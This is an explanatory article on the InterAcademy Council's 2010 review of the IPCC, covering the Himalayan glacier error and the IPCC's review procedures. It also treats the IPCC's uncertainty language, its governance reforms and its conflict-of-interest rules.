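# The InterAcademy Council's 2010 Review of the IPCC

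## Why the IPCC was reviewed, and how it checks its drafts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded it in 1988. It does no research of its own. Every five or six years more than a thousand volunteer scientists read what others have published and write an assessment report in four volumes: physical science (the work of Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working Group II), ways to cut emissions (Working Group III), and a shorter synthesis of all three.

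In 2010, after an embarrassing error in the IPCC's 2007 report became known, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council for an outside review of how the IPCC produces its reports. The world's science academies had set up the council to advise international organisations. Its review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), made 22 recommendations.

### How the IPCC makes a report

The Panel consists of the member governments (194 in 2010) and takes the main decisions in plenary session. An assessment begins with a scoping meeting, where invited scientists, other experts and officials sketch what the report should cover. The Panel later approves an outline. It also elects the IPCC Chair and the rest of the Bureau, the 31 people who oversee the work. In practice, the Co-chairs of the three Working Groups are the Bureau's most powerful members. They and their Vice Chairs choose the authors,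 mostly from lists that governments and observer organisations send in.

Lead Authors then write a first draft of each chapter, and outside experts review it. The authors answer the comments and produce a second draft, which goes to the same experts and now also to governments. Each chapter also has two or more Review Editors, scientists who do no drafting but check that the authors deal properly with reviewers' comments. The Lead Authors keep the final say over the text.

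The final step is the review of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists are most likely to read. Government delegates go through it line by line, with scientists in the room who can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters. The IPCC (2013) reserves the word "approval" for this procedure. Governments only "accept" the chapters, meaning they judge them comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. The accuracy of the chapters therefore depends on authors, reviewers and Review Editors.

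### The commission

In the first of two controversies that arose close together, somebody released, without permission, emails between researchers at the University of East Anglia and colleagues at other institutions. Many of these researchers had worked on IPCC reports, and critics read the emails as evidence that they had tried to misrepresent data. The InterAcademy Council committee said little about the emails. Drawing on a separate inquiry into them and a Dutch review of the 2007 report, it identified the main problems as an unwillingness to share data with critics and poor handling of freedom-of-information requests.

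A second affair concerned the IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Hood (2010) reported for the news agency AFP on 18 January that the IPCC would look into the claim, and that one expert said he had warned of the mistake. Polls in the United States and Britain showed falling confidence in climate science. Many scientists objected that neither affair affected the main findings on human influence, and Peter Gleick and 253 co-authors wrote to *Science* to defend the field.

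According to the IPCC, Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, and Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's Chair, requested the review on 10 March 2010. UNEP, one of the IPCC's two parent agencies, paid for much of it through a $950,000 contract with the InterAcademy Council. Despite these ties, the review committee worked separately from both the UN and the IPCC, and it invited critics such as the climatologist John Christy to speak. Twelve outside experts reviewed the committee's draft.

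Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the twelve-member committee. The committee met three times, held smaller meetings in Brazil, China and the United States, and sent out a questionnaire that anyone could also answer online. More than 400 people contributed. The committee had about four months to do all this, because governments wanted the report by 30 August in time for their October session, and it admitted that it had left some issues aside.

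The committee's remit excluded climate science itself and whether the 2007 report had represented that science correctly. Its main conclusion, that the process "has been successful overall", is therefore a judgment of the procedure and does not prove that any given IPCC finding is right. The committee also called some "fundamental changes" essential, and its best evidence that they were needed was a single paragraph about ice.

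### The glacier paragraph

The paragraph was in the Asia chapter of the Working Group II volume. It put the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It also projected that the total area of ice would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The source was a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF.

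The IPCC keeps every review comment together with the authors' reply, so the committee could reconstruct what happened. Six experts reviewed this section in the first draft, and none criticized it. Experts made twelve comments on the second draft, two of them about the claim.

David Saltz, of Ben Gurion University, pointed out that the two sentences contradicted each other: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one", and both sentences went to print. Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, doubted that the claim held for the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the range, and gave references to show that some were expanding. The authors answered that they had been unable to get the references and would consider them for the final version. The committee looked them up. One paper described widespread glacier expansion in the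 central Karakoram in the late 1990s, and another concluded that the western Himalaya was responding to warming differently from the east.

In two more comments, a member of the Working Group's own support staff complained that the section had hardly any references. The authors replied, "More references added". RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, noted that the WWF report appears in neither the first nor the second draft, and The Independent also reported that the authors added the citation only after reviewers had questioned the claim. It looks very much as if the authors included the claim first and found a source for it afterwards.

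The Indian government also questioned the glacier claim. In its comments on the draft Summary for Policymakers, it called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be removed. The writing team dropped the claim when it cut and reworded that part of the summary, but the claim remained in the chapter.

The committee named two failures. The authors had not carefully considered thoughtful comments, and the Review Editors had not made them do so or seen to it that the text reflected a real controversy. It added that the Lead Authors had not examined the WWF report closely enough. When the committee member Peter Williams presented the findings to governments at Busan, South Korea, in October 2010, he called the error avoidable but pointed out that three comments had identified it, out of some 90,000 on the whole report. (The written review has two relevant expert comments;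 he may have been counting India's.)

"Identified" slightly overstates what the reviewers did. Saltz caught an inconsistency, Fowler a regional exception and India a missing source, but none of them commented that 2035 was wrong. A Lead Author who took all three comments seriously would probably have found the mistake. Still, the paragraph had not reached anyone in the review who already knew the date was impossible, even though Working Group I covers the science of ice. The committee also saw this gap, and suggested recruiting reviewers from the other Working Groups for claims that support key conclusions.

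The date is older than the WWF report. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* traces it to a 1999 *New Scientist* interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain about unpublished research. WWF quoted Hasnain, and the IPCC's authors then quoted WWF, both without checking. But Hasnain told The Christian Science Monitor that he had never put forward such a date, and that he had seen the mistake ten years earlier but had not asked for a correction because it was not in a scientific journal.

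Graham Cogley, a glaciologist in Canada and one of the first to raise the alarm, believes that somebody misread a 1996 UNESCO report, which gave the year as 2350. The Independent found nearly the same wording as the IPCC's in an article in the magazine *Down to Earth*, which had misquoted the glaciologist Kotlyakov. His figures were for all the world's mountain glaciers outside the polar regions, and his date was also 2350. That would explain the contradiction Saltz spotted, since one sentence was about the Himalaya and the other about most of the planet. The accounts conflict on who first wrote 2035, and the question may never be settled. But an author who checked WWF's reference would have found that it led to a magazine interview.

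### What else the committee found

One bad paragraph in a report of nearly 3,000 pages proves little. The committee argued more broadly that the IPCC's checks on its drafts no longer kept pace with the size of its assessments. Between the first assessment and the fourth, the number of authors tripled and the reports became four times as long. The relevant literature grew from about 5,000 publications in 1991–1995 to about 19,000 in 2001–2005. Working Group II's 2007 volume alone received some 37,000 review comments, including more than 1,500 on the Asia chapter. Authors had to document a response to every one, on a tight schedule.

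The committee therefore recommended that the Review Editors write a summary of the most significant issues soon after each review. Authors would answer those in detail, give short answers to other points of substance, and ignore editorial remarks. This seems sensible, but it depends on the editors noticing which issues are significant, and Saltz's one-line query could easily have been mistaken for an editorial remark.

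Almost everyone the committee heard from wanted stronger Review Editors. The editors already had the authority to insist on proper answers, but they did not always ask authors to explain why they had rejected a comment. The committee recommended only that the IPCC "encourage" them to use their authority fully. It conceded in its discussion that none of this would make the review truly independent, because the Co-chairs, who are responsible for producing the report, also choose the Review Editors. The US National Research Council avoids this problem by having a standing committee of about 30 academy members oversee its reviews, with staff from outside the units that write the reports. The InterAcademy Council committee suggested a similar group for the IPCC, or an outside scientific body, but it doubted that any existing body had both the legitimacy and the capacity, and it made no formal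 recommendation.

On grey literature, meaning sources that have not appeared in peer-reviewed journals, the committee resisted the obvious reaction to the WWF affair. Some respondents wanted a ban. A count of the 14,000 references in the 2001 report shows what a ban would cost:

| Volume of the 2001 report | Share of references that were peer-reviewed articles |
|---|---|
| Working Group I (physical science) | 84% |
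| Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) | 59% |
| Working Group III (cutting emissions) | 36% |

Much of what is known about adaptation or energy technology appears in reports by governments, companies, the World Bank or farmers' cooperatives. The IPCC's rules already required authors to assess such sources critically and to label them in the reference list as not peer-reviewed. The committee searched the 2007 volumes and found few such labels. It asked the IPCC to enforce the rule, give better guidance on judging these sources, and say which kinds are unacceptable.

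Many participants did not know why the Co-chairs had picked some authors and passed over others. Scientists from developing countries complained that their governments did not always nominate the best candidates, through ignorance or for political reasons. Five of seven regional chapters had at most one Contributing Author from outside the region, though some leading experts on a region live elsewhere. The committee recommended formal selection criteria and a mix of local and outside experts.

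Line-by-line approval of the summaries drew more complaints than any other step. Sessions run for days and often end with an all-night meeting, which favours delegates with stamina and countries with large delegations. Respondents worried about political rewording, although the committee thought rival agendas might cancel out. It also reported a Dutch finding that the Working Group II summary emphasised negative impacts more than the chapters did, an emphasis governments had agreed to. The same summary also had problems with vague statements of "high confidence". The committee considered having delegates adopt the text section by section, but recommended only that governments send written comments before the session.

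### What the IPCC changed

Governments took up the review at Busan and settled most of the issues it raised over the next three sessions, ending in June 2012. They welcomed the review but did not always admit fault. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *32nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-32)* (2010), a record of the negotiations, the Panel replied on author selection that formal criteria already existed. By then the IPCC had also chosen the 831 authors and Review Editors for its next report. The procedures in force in 2013 nevertheless go a good way towards what the committee wanted. They set aims for each author team: a range of views and expertise, a mix of newcomers and veterans, gender balance, and at least one and normally two or more members from developing countries. The Bureau must report to the Panel on how it chose the authors, and regional chapters may draw on experts from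 outside the region whose contribution is essential.

The IPCC's rules on grey literature now bar blogs, social networking sites, broadcasts and personal communications as sources, and generally bar newspapers and magazines. Each chapter team must review the quality of every source before using it. But under the IPCC procedures of 2013, all sources go into one reference list, and those that lack peer review no longer have to be marked, although the committee had advised marking them. Delegates at Busan had noted, as a reason for caution, that some grey literature goes through review as rigorous as any journal's.

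The new rules would not necessarily have stopped the 2035 claim. They would have barred citing the *New Scientist* interview directly, but they still allow a campaign group's report that repeats the interview if IPCC authors vouch for it. Those who wrote the 2007 assessment were already required to check such sources.

The role of the Review Editors shows the least change. Under the 2013 procedures each chapter has two to four of them, and they must submit a written report on the review. But the Working Group's Bureau still selects them, and one of them should normally be a member of that Bureau. The procedures do not require the early summary of major issues that the committee proposed. Whether editors now press authors harder in practice cannot be judged from the rules. That would require comparing comments, replies and final text, as the committee did for the glacier paragraph. Such a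 comparison is possible because the IPCC publishes drafts, comments and responses once a report is finished.

Governments did amend the procedures to include the round of written comments before approval. This was a modest change, because the committee's own diagram of the old process already showed governments commenting on the final draft. It has not made approval quick. About 300 delegates took eleven days to negotiate the 2021 Working Group I summary line by line, according to IISD's *IPCC Assessment of Climate Change Science Finds Many Changes Are Irreversible*, although the pandemic had forced that session online, which probably slowed the talks.

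In the current, seventh assessment, governments have argued about their own review of the drafts. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that at the October 2025 session they again could not agree on a timetable. Many wanted the reports finished in time for the 2028 stocktake under the Paris Agreement, while others insisted on more time to review the drafts.

The clearest innovation is one that the committee never formally recommended. In May 2011 the Panel adopted a protocol for dealing with alleged errors in published reports. As the IPCC (2013) later amended it, a claim about a chapter takes this route:

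1. Anyone may report an error to the Secretariat, which passes it to the current Co-chairs of the Working Group concerned.
2. The Co-chairs and their Bureau decide whether the claim deserves action. If they all agree that it does not, the case closes.
3. Otherwise they consult the chapter's lead authors. If the authors admit the error, they normally draft a correction for the Bureau to approve.
4. If the authors deny it, a small group that includes two Bureau members looks at the text. Should the dispute continue, the IPCC Chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter or in the leadership or authorship of either the old or the current assessment.
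5. If there is still no agreement, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", a statement that the issue remains open until the next assessment.

The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It excludes newer research and differences of opinion, limits that the IPCC (2024) repeated in a factsheet. The 2035 claim would clearly qualify. The weak point is the second step, where the IPCC's own officers can dismiss a claim of error before any independent expert has seen it, and the protocol provides no appeal.

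The IPCC is using the protocol, and it now corrects reports even years after publication. Its *Errata & Citations* page lists corrections to every volume of the sixth assessment, the latest dated October 2025, and a January 2023 correction to a 2005 special report on carbon capture. The corrections do not show whether fewer errors get into the published reports in the first place. The log of complaints is internal, so outsiders do not know how many the Co-chairs rejected.

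## How the IPCC words its certainty

The committee found many statements in the 2007 report that may well be true but are worded with more certainty than the evidence allows. An erratum can fix a wrong date, but it is of little use for this problem. The report used guidance notes that the IPCC (2005) had issued to keep the wording consistent. The notes provided three scales.

The level-of-understanding scale had no numbers. Authors rated the amount of evidence as limited, medium or much, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They reported the two ratings together, for example as "high agreement, medium evidence".

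The confidence scale expressed the chance that a statement was correct. "Very high confidence" meant at least 9 in 10, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10, and "very low" less than 1 in 10.

The likelihood scale expressed the probability of a well-defined outcome. Working Group I added three terms to the official seven:

| Term | Probability | In the official guidance? |
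|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% | yes |
| Extremely likely | over 95% | no |
| Very likely | over 90% | yes |
| Likely | over 66% | yes |
| More likely than not | over 50% | no |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% | yes |
| Unlikely | under 33% | yes |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | yes |
| Extremely unlikely | under 5% | no |
| Exceptionally unlikely | under 1% | yes |

The notes let authors use the numerical scales when a finding had "high agreement, much evidence", but also whenever else they thought it appropriate. In practice, the Working Groups used different scales. Working Group I relied mainly on likelihood, supported by 90% confidence intervals and probability distributions. Working Group II relied mainly on confidence, and Working Group III used only the level-of-understanding scale. Readers of all three summaries had no way to convert one group's terms into another's.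 In a paper for the Busan session, the IPCC (2010) conceded that the dividing line between the scales had been unclear and that this had confused readers.

### What the committee objected to

In the best-known example, Working Group II's summary warned with high confidence, or about 8 chances in 10, that harvests from unirrigated land in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The InterAcademy Council committee noted that this claim rested on a small number of unpublished studies. Another high-confidence claim, that adapting to sea-level rise could cost at least 5–10% of GDP, had the same basis. Rating both claims on the level-of-understanding scale would have shown at once that the evidence was weak.

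The committee added in a footnote that the words "up to" arguably make the African claim certain to be true. A fall of only 1% would satisfy the claim, even though its wording is alarming.

Many of the summary's 71 conclusions about future impacts had a similar problem, because they gave no date and no climate scenario. One, for example, projected less summer rain in Central and Eastern Europe, greater health risks from heatwaves, less productive forests and more peat fires, all with high confidence. Another projected, with "very high confidence", that nearly all European regions would be "negatively affected by some future impacts of climate change". It is hard to imagine what could refute that. The committee thought authors had an incentive to be vague, because they could safely attach more confidence to a vaguer statement.

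The committee criticized Working Group I less, since it supplied statistics alongside the words, but doubted that the group needed a confidence scale as well as a likelihood scale. For example, one could have very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes (the odds are 1 in 36), but it is simpler to say that two sixes are extremely unlikely. The example is a little unfair, because everybody knows the odds for fair dice, whereas a climate model may give odds of 1 in 36 and be a bad model. A confidence rating can therefore add something to a likelihood, though the 2007 report did not make clear what.

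The extra likelihood terms made some categories overlap. An event with a probability of 0.55 is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not", so two careful authors could describe the same number differently.

The committee mostly approved of Working Group III leaving out probabilities. Of the 26 main conclusions in the group's summary, 22 were qualitative. Where the group did give numbers, they usually came from sets of economic models. For example, it estimated that cutting emissions would change global GDP in 2030 by between a 3% loss and a small gain. Such a range collects best estimates from models built on different assumptions. It is not a prediction interval, because the models don't provide a probability that the range contains the true value. The models could all share a mistake that puts the true value outside the range.

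### How readers understand the words

Even a well-chosen term fails if readers misunderstand it. For this point, the committee relied on an experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, aged 18 to 71, and showed them 13 sentences from the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

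The volunteers were in four groups. The first saw only the words. The second could open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. The third saw the IPCC's numerical range printed beside each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range.

Being able to consult the table helped readers very little. "Very likely" means over 90%, but only 6% of the people who could consult the table gave a range entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who could not. Without printed numbers, the median best estimate for "very likely" was 86%, close to the defined range, but a quarter of the subjects put it below 70%. Readers placed nearly all the terms closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC defines them. The median estimate for "very unlikely", which means under 10%, was 33%.

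Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better. It cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41% and lowered the median estimate for "very unlikely" to 17%. Even so, about two in five estimates fell outside a range that readers could see on the screen.

The results for the "unlikely" terms deserve some caution. To get enough sentences of this kind, Budescu and his co-authors reworded four sentences, and three became double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Anyone who lost track of the second negative would have answered with a high number. The results for "likely" and "very likely" do not have this problem.

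The committee also worried about how authors arrive at their probabilities. In a formal expert elicitation, an interviewer follows a set protocol to get probabilities from experts. IPCC teams usually talk until they agree. The committee cited studies in which informal methods gave less weight to extreme outcomes than formal elicitation did. This matters for climate change because the unlikely outcomes include the worst ones.

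### Six recommendations and a note already under way

The committee made six recommendations on uncertainty, and at Busan the Panel agreed with all of them, according to the IPCC's *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session* (2010). The main result was the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). It is less clear how much the review influenced this note.

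The Working Group Co-chairs met at Jasper Ridge, California, on 6–7 July 2010 and decided to update the 2005 guidance. The review came out on 30 August. The revisions were still under way on 20 September, the draft went to Busan in October, and the final text is from November. At Busan, Chris Field, a Co-chair of Working Group II, told delegates that the guidance predated the review and already met almost all of its recommendations, according to IISD's *32nd Session of the IPCC* (2010). The decision to update and the July discussions did predate the review, but the draft given to delegates cited the review and included a commitment to address its main points. Field had also taken part in one of the committee's meetings, so the committee and the Co-chairs may have influenced each other.

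The note meets the recommendations to different degrees:

| The committee's recommendation | The 2010 note | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the level-of-understanding scale in every summary | Authors rate evidence and agreement for every key finding, but mostly present only confidence or likelihood | Partly |
| Give a traceable account of how authors reached each rating | Authors must do so in the chapter text | Yes, on paper |
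| Give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and state their basis | Authors should have "high" or "very high" confidence before they assign a likelihood to an outcome | Largely |
| Do not use the confidence scale to put probabilities on ill-defined outcomes | Confidence levels no longer have numbers | Yes |
| State likelihood in numbers as well as words | Numbers appear in the note's table; authors need not print them beside the words | Partly |
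| Use formal expert elicitation where practical | Authors should "consider" it when appropriate | Weakly |

The Co-chairs thought they had gone further than the committee's first recommendation, because the rating of evidence and agreement now underlies every finding. But the committee wanted that rating in the summaries, where ministers would see it. Someone who reads only "medium confidence" cannot tell whether there are few studies or many that conflict.

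The idea of a traceable account also predates the review, since the 2005 guidance had urged authors to provide one. The committee complained that nobody could tell whose judgments the ratings reflected. Governments at Busan asked for more detail on this point. The November text defines a traceable account somewhat more fully than the October draft, but it does not require authors to record who made each judgment.

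The note at least offers a simple substitute for elicitation. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggested that each author write down a personal assessment before the discussion starts.

The October draft listed only the seven official likelihood terms, which would have removed the overlap at 0.55. The final version keeps the overlap because it again allows Working Group I's three extra terms "when appropriate".

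### What happened to "confidence"

The committee had objected to applying a numerical confidence scale to vague statements. The IPCC kept the scale but removed the numbers. "High confidence", which used to mean about 8 in 10, now expresses the authors' overall judgment of a finding's validity, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. The note forbids reading it as a probability.

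This separates confidence from likelihood, and so answers the dice objection reasonably well. Confidence now describes how far to trust the basis for the odds that a likelihood term expresses. However, authors need not state their confidence beside a likelihood if that confidence is high or very high. A "likely" on its own therefore implies high or very high confidence, which only readers who know the convention will notice.

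The new scale uses the same five terms as in 2007, so a reader who compares the two reports sees identical words with different meanings. It also has no numbers, so nobody can test it the way they could, at least in principle, test the old one, by checking whether about 80% of "high confidence" statements turned out to be true. There is no fixed rule for deriving confidence from evidence and agreement, and two author teams may give different levels to the same combination. At Busan, Ottmar Edenhofer, a Co-chair of Working Group III, called for a clear procedure for this step, and the United Kingdom warned that the guidance could still be interpreted in various ways.

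Vague findings can still receive high confidence. The IPCC now instructs its authors not to make findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning", but the authors decide when that has happened.

### The African statement under the new rules

The claim about African harvests shows what the note changes. An author would have to begin by saying what the claim is about, which means naming the countries, the emissions scenario and the years used for comparison. The evidence is a few unpublished studies, so it rates as "limited". The committee did not report whether those studies agreed with one another. Suppose that they did not. The note then rules out a confidence level and leaves only the summary terms for evidence and agreement. The finding might read:

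> For countries A and B under emissions scenario C, a few unpublished studies project that rain-fed crop yields could be up to 50% lower in 2020 than in the baseline years (limited evidence, low agreement).

The chapter would also have to explain how its authors judged the studies. If the evidence that yields would fall at all was stronger than the evidence for the 50% figure, they could state the direction of change as a separate finding with its own confidence level.

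Written out like this, the claim looks too weak for a summary aimed at governments, and a sensible author would probably drop it. Prompting authors to drop such claims may be the note's most useful effect. But a Lead Author who took the 2005 guidance seriously would also have avoided "high confidence", because the finding had little evidence behind it. The committee blamed the error largely on authors who had not followed the rules, and the new rules will also work only if authors follow them.

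### How the new language has fared

The 2010 note left the likelihood words and their boundaries almost unchanged, so experiments with those words still apply. Budescu (2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting on communication in Oslo, described later work with several samples of the public. In every sample, people took the statements to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing numbers beside the words again helped. The Illinois result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one university town.

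Budescu and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to adopt the combined format. They had also suggested fitting the range to the evidence, so that one finding might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that two Indian IPCC authors disagreed about the idea. Budescu and his colleagues acknowledged that words help a committee reach agreement, because people with different probabilities in mind can all accept "likely".

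In *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, a post on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, one of Budescu's co-authors credited the 2009 experiment with part of the IPCC's change of guidance. The guidance note does not cite the experiment, but the committee did, so any influence probably came through the committee. The IPCC did not fully adopt the experiment's main lesson. Its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), an annex to the note, promised only to highlight the numerical definitions more often.

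Many organisations besides the IPCC have official lists of probability words, but the lists differ greatly and few have ever been tested, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues observed in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017). They developed methods for building such a list from evidence about how people understand the terms.

Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, published the same day as Working Group II's part of the Fifth Assessment Report, praised the long effort to agree on a common language but doubted that it always made things clearer. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of the IPCC's later special reports, noted standing criticisms that authors had applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear.

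The Co-chairs had expected the reverse. Their annex presented the note as more explicit than the old guidance about how confidence and likelihood differ, and its wording is. But specialists count its scales differently. Janzwood finds three, because he includes the ratings of evidence and agreement, while *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on the IPCC, counts two, as the note itself does. If specialists can differ on this, ministers will probably struggle with the language too.

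The 2010 note was still in use as the Seventh Assessment began. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a February workshop in Reading, cites it as the basis for confidence statements. Members of the workshop's steering committee wrote the briefing, which the IPCC has not endorsed, and suggested supplementing the note with GRADE, a method that health researchers use to rate a body of evidence. GRADE assessors typically check for bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and selective publication by journals. Such a checklist would help with the step from evidence to a level of confidence, which Edenhofer worried about at Busan.

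The briefing also rejects letting AI assign the ratings, partly because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. That argument is weak on its own, since Mastrandrea and colleagues had also warned of overconfidence in groups of human experts.

Any change would now have to fit around existing drafts. Working Group I scheduled the expert review of its first draft for 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

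## Management, conflicts of interest and public communication

Better rules for authors achieve little unless someone has the authority to act when something goes wrong. The InterAcademy Council committee found that the IPCC's management had hardly changed since 1988, although its reports and audience had grown enormously.

The Panel met only about once a year. The Bureau could settle some matters between sessions, but it had no effective way to carry out the Panel's main duties. The parent agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP, exercised only modest oversight. The Working Groups disbanded once their reports were out, so the Secretariat in Geneva was the only unit that kept running between assessments. It had ten people. Until 2005 it had only five, according to the IPCC leadership's response to the review (IPCC, 2010).

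Those leaders had tried to fill the gap themselves. In 2006 Pachauri, the IPCC's Chair, formed an Executive Team with the Vice Chairs, the Co-chairs, the Secretary and the heads of the Working Groups' support staff. It met monthly, usually online. But it had no formal authority, and others in the IPCC sometimes ignored or overturned its decisions.

The IPCC's response to the glacier error showed this weakness. It issued an official statement on 20 January 2010, more than a month after the error had become widely known, and did not make clear whether there had been an error or whether a correction would follow. IPCC leaders blamed a vacancy in the Secretariat's top communications job and a breakdown in relations with the disbanded Working Groups. Both explanations are plausible, but a well-managed organisation should be able to respond publicly while one job is vacant. The Executive Team did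 better a few weeks later, when it decided to seek an independent review and the Secretary wrote to governments about it.

### What governments decided

Governments agreed at Busan in October 2010 to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and a communications strategy, and asked task groups to work on the harder questions. They made most of the decisions at Abu Dhabi in May 2011. They added procedures for handling conflicts of interest at Kampala that November, and in Geneva in June 2012 they completed what the IPCC (2012) called a review of its "constitution".

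| The committee's recommendation | What governments decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An Executive Committee with three independent members | Abu Dhabi: a committee of the IPCC's own elected leaders | Altered |
| An elected Executive Director | Abu Dhabi: the head of the Secretariat remains an appointed official | Refused |
| One term for the Chair and the Co-chairs | Abu Dhabi: one term, with possible exceptions; Geneva: new election rules | Mostly accepted |
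| Formal qualifications and duties for the Bureau | Abu Dhabi: written duties, but only "appropriate" qualifications | Partly accepted |
| A rigorous conflict-of-interest policy | Abu Dhabi: the policy; Kampala: procedures and form | Accepted |
| A communications strategy | Abu Dhabi: guidance; Geneva: the strategy | Accepted |

The committee wanted a small Executive Committee, ideally with no more than 12 members. Its three independent members would come from universities, companies or non-governmental organisations outside the UN, and some of them from outside climate research. Peter Williams told governments at Busan that many organisations have such members to act as a "voice of reason". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the United Kingdom, France and Slovenia liked the idea, but the United States, Australia, Brazil and several others questioned it.

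The Executive Team also had doubts about including outsiders. It suggested that they might advise without a vote, and wondered whether they would add anything, since the IPCC already includes governments with the full range of opinion. But those governments are not outsiders to the IPCC, even though they disagree about climate policy.

A draft that the IPCC (2011) circulated in April still listed two non-voting external members of the Executive Committee, in square brackets because the matter was open. Governments left them out of the final decision, which the IPCC (2011) published after the session, and essentially gave the old Executive Team a formal mandate. The members are the Chair, the Vice Chairs and the Co-chairs of the Working Groups and of the task force on greenhouse gas inventories, thirteen people at the time. The head of the Secretariat and the heads of the support units attend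 as advisers, and the committee may invite others to a meeting.

They also weakened that mandate. The draft would have let the Executive Committee "act on behalf of the Panel" on urgent issues and settle disagreements by a vote. The final text lets it only "address" such issues and requires it to work by consensus. If members disagree on an urgent matter, the Chair may decide alone and report to the Panel afterwards, even though an independent view would be most useful in just these situations.

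The Executive Committee has at least met often. The IPCC's *Meetings of the Executive Committee* lists 134 meetings up to July 2025, roughly one a month in recent years, with a published report for each. The committee met three times in March 2020, as the pandemic was closing borders. But the list shows no meeting between 7 January and 3 September 2015, even though Pachauri resigned that February. The members may well have consulted informally, but the gap is still odd for a body meant to deal with urgent matters.

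### The Secretariat and the Chair

The proposed Executive Director was to be a senior scientist who could deal with the Co-chairs as an equal, speak for the IPCC and stand in for the part-time Chair. The Panel would elect this person for a single assessment. Governments showed little enthusiasm. UN bodies normally appoint such officials, and the Executive Team doubted that an election would attract the best manager. It was also unclear who would employ the director, because the Secretary worked for WMO and the deputy post belonged to UNEP. Russia and Slovenia preferred the humbler-sounding title "Executive Secretary".

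The task group concluded that the existing job description already covered most of what the committee wanted. That may be true of its wording, but the committee had complained that the Secretary lacked the autonomy of executive directors elsewhere, and a job description does not provide autonomy. Governments kept the functions "largely as presently defined".

Pachauri's own future drew more attention than any of this. The committee thought that the existing two-term limit, which allowed a chair to serve twelve years, was too long for a field as contested as climate change. Pachauri had won his second term in 2008. According to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*, the committee's chairman, Harold Shapiro, insisted that the proposal to shorten the limit had nothing to do with Pachauri, and Pachauri said that the recommendations were "forward looking"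 and that governments had elected him to complete the Fifth Assessment.

Hoesung Lee, a Vice Chair, presided over the plenary debate on term limits at Busan to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. China wanted to keep two terms, partly to help leaders from developing countries and those whose first language is not English. Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that those groups had plenty of talent. Others worried about continuity, and Australia answered that a second term only postpones the break in continuity.

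The Panel also noted at Busan that new election rules could apply only to later elections. The limit adopted at Abu Dhabi therefore left Pachauri in office. Even if it had applied to him, it would have made little difference, since the old rules already barred a third term. Only a limit that ended his current term early could have removed him, and governments never seriously considered one. He resigned in 2015 for a reason unrelated to the review.

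The IPCC's election rules (2023) still include the one-term limit, with the exception that allows one further term if the Panel agrees. The limit applies to terms "in a particular office", so people can still move up. Lee went from Vice Chair to Chair in 2015, and Jim Skea, the Chair since 2023, had earlier been a Vice Chair and then a Co-chair of Working Group III. Such moves address much of the worry about continuity, but they also mean that the limit brings in fewer new people than "one term" suggests.

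### What counts as a conflict of interest

Before the review, the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors, although WMO and UN rules covered the Secretariat's staff. This was not unusual. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, another large international review of science, had no such policy either.

The InterAcademy Council committee defined a conflict of interest as a financial or other interest that significantly impairs a person's objectivity or gives somebody an unfair competitive advantage. It distinguished this from a strong view. If a scientist has argued for years that sea levels will rise quickly, the IPCC can balance that view by adding a colleague who disagrees. But a scientist who owns shares in a company that builds sea walls has a conflict, because the report could affect the value of those shares, and adding a colleague without shares does not remove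 it.

The committee mentioned questions that Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, had raised about Pachauri's advisory and board roles at energy companies. These questions were outside its remit, so it did not investigate them and made no finding for or against the Chair. An audit by KPMG, commissioned by Pachauri's institute in Delhi, had found no sign that he profited personally from these roles. The committee recommended a policy that would let the IPCC examine such questions itself.

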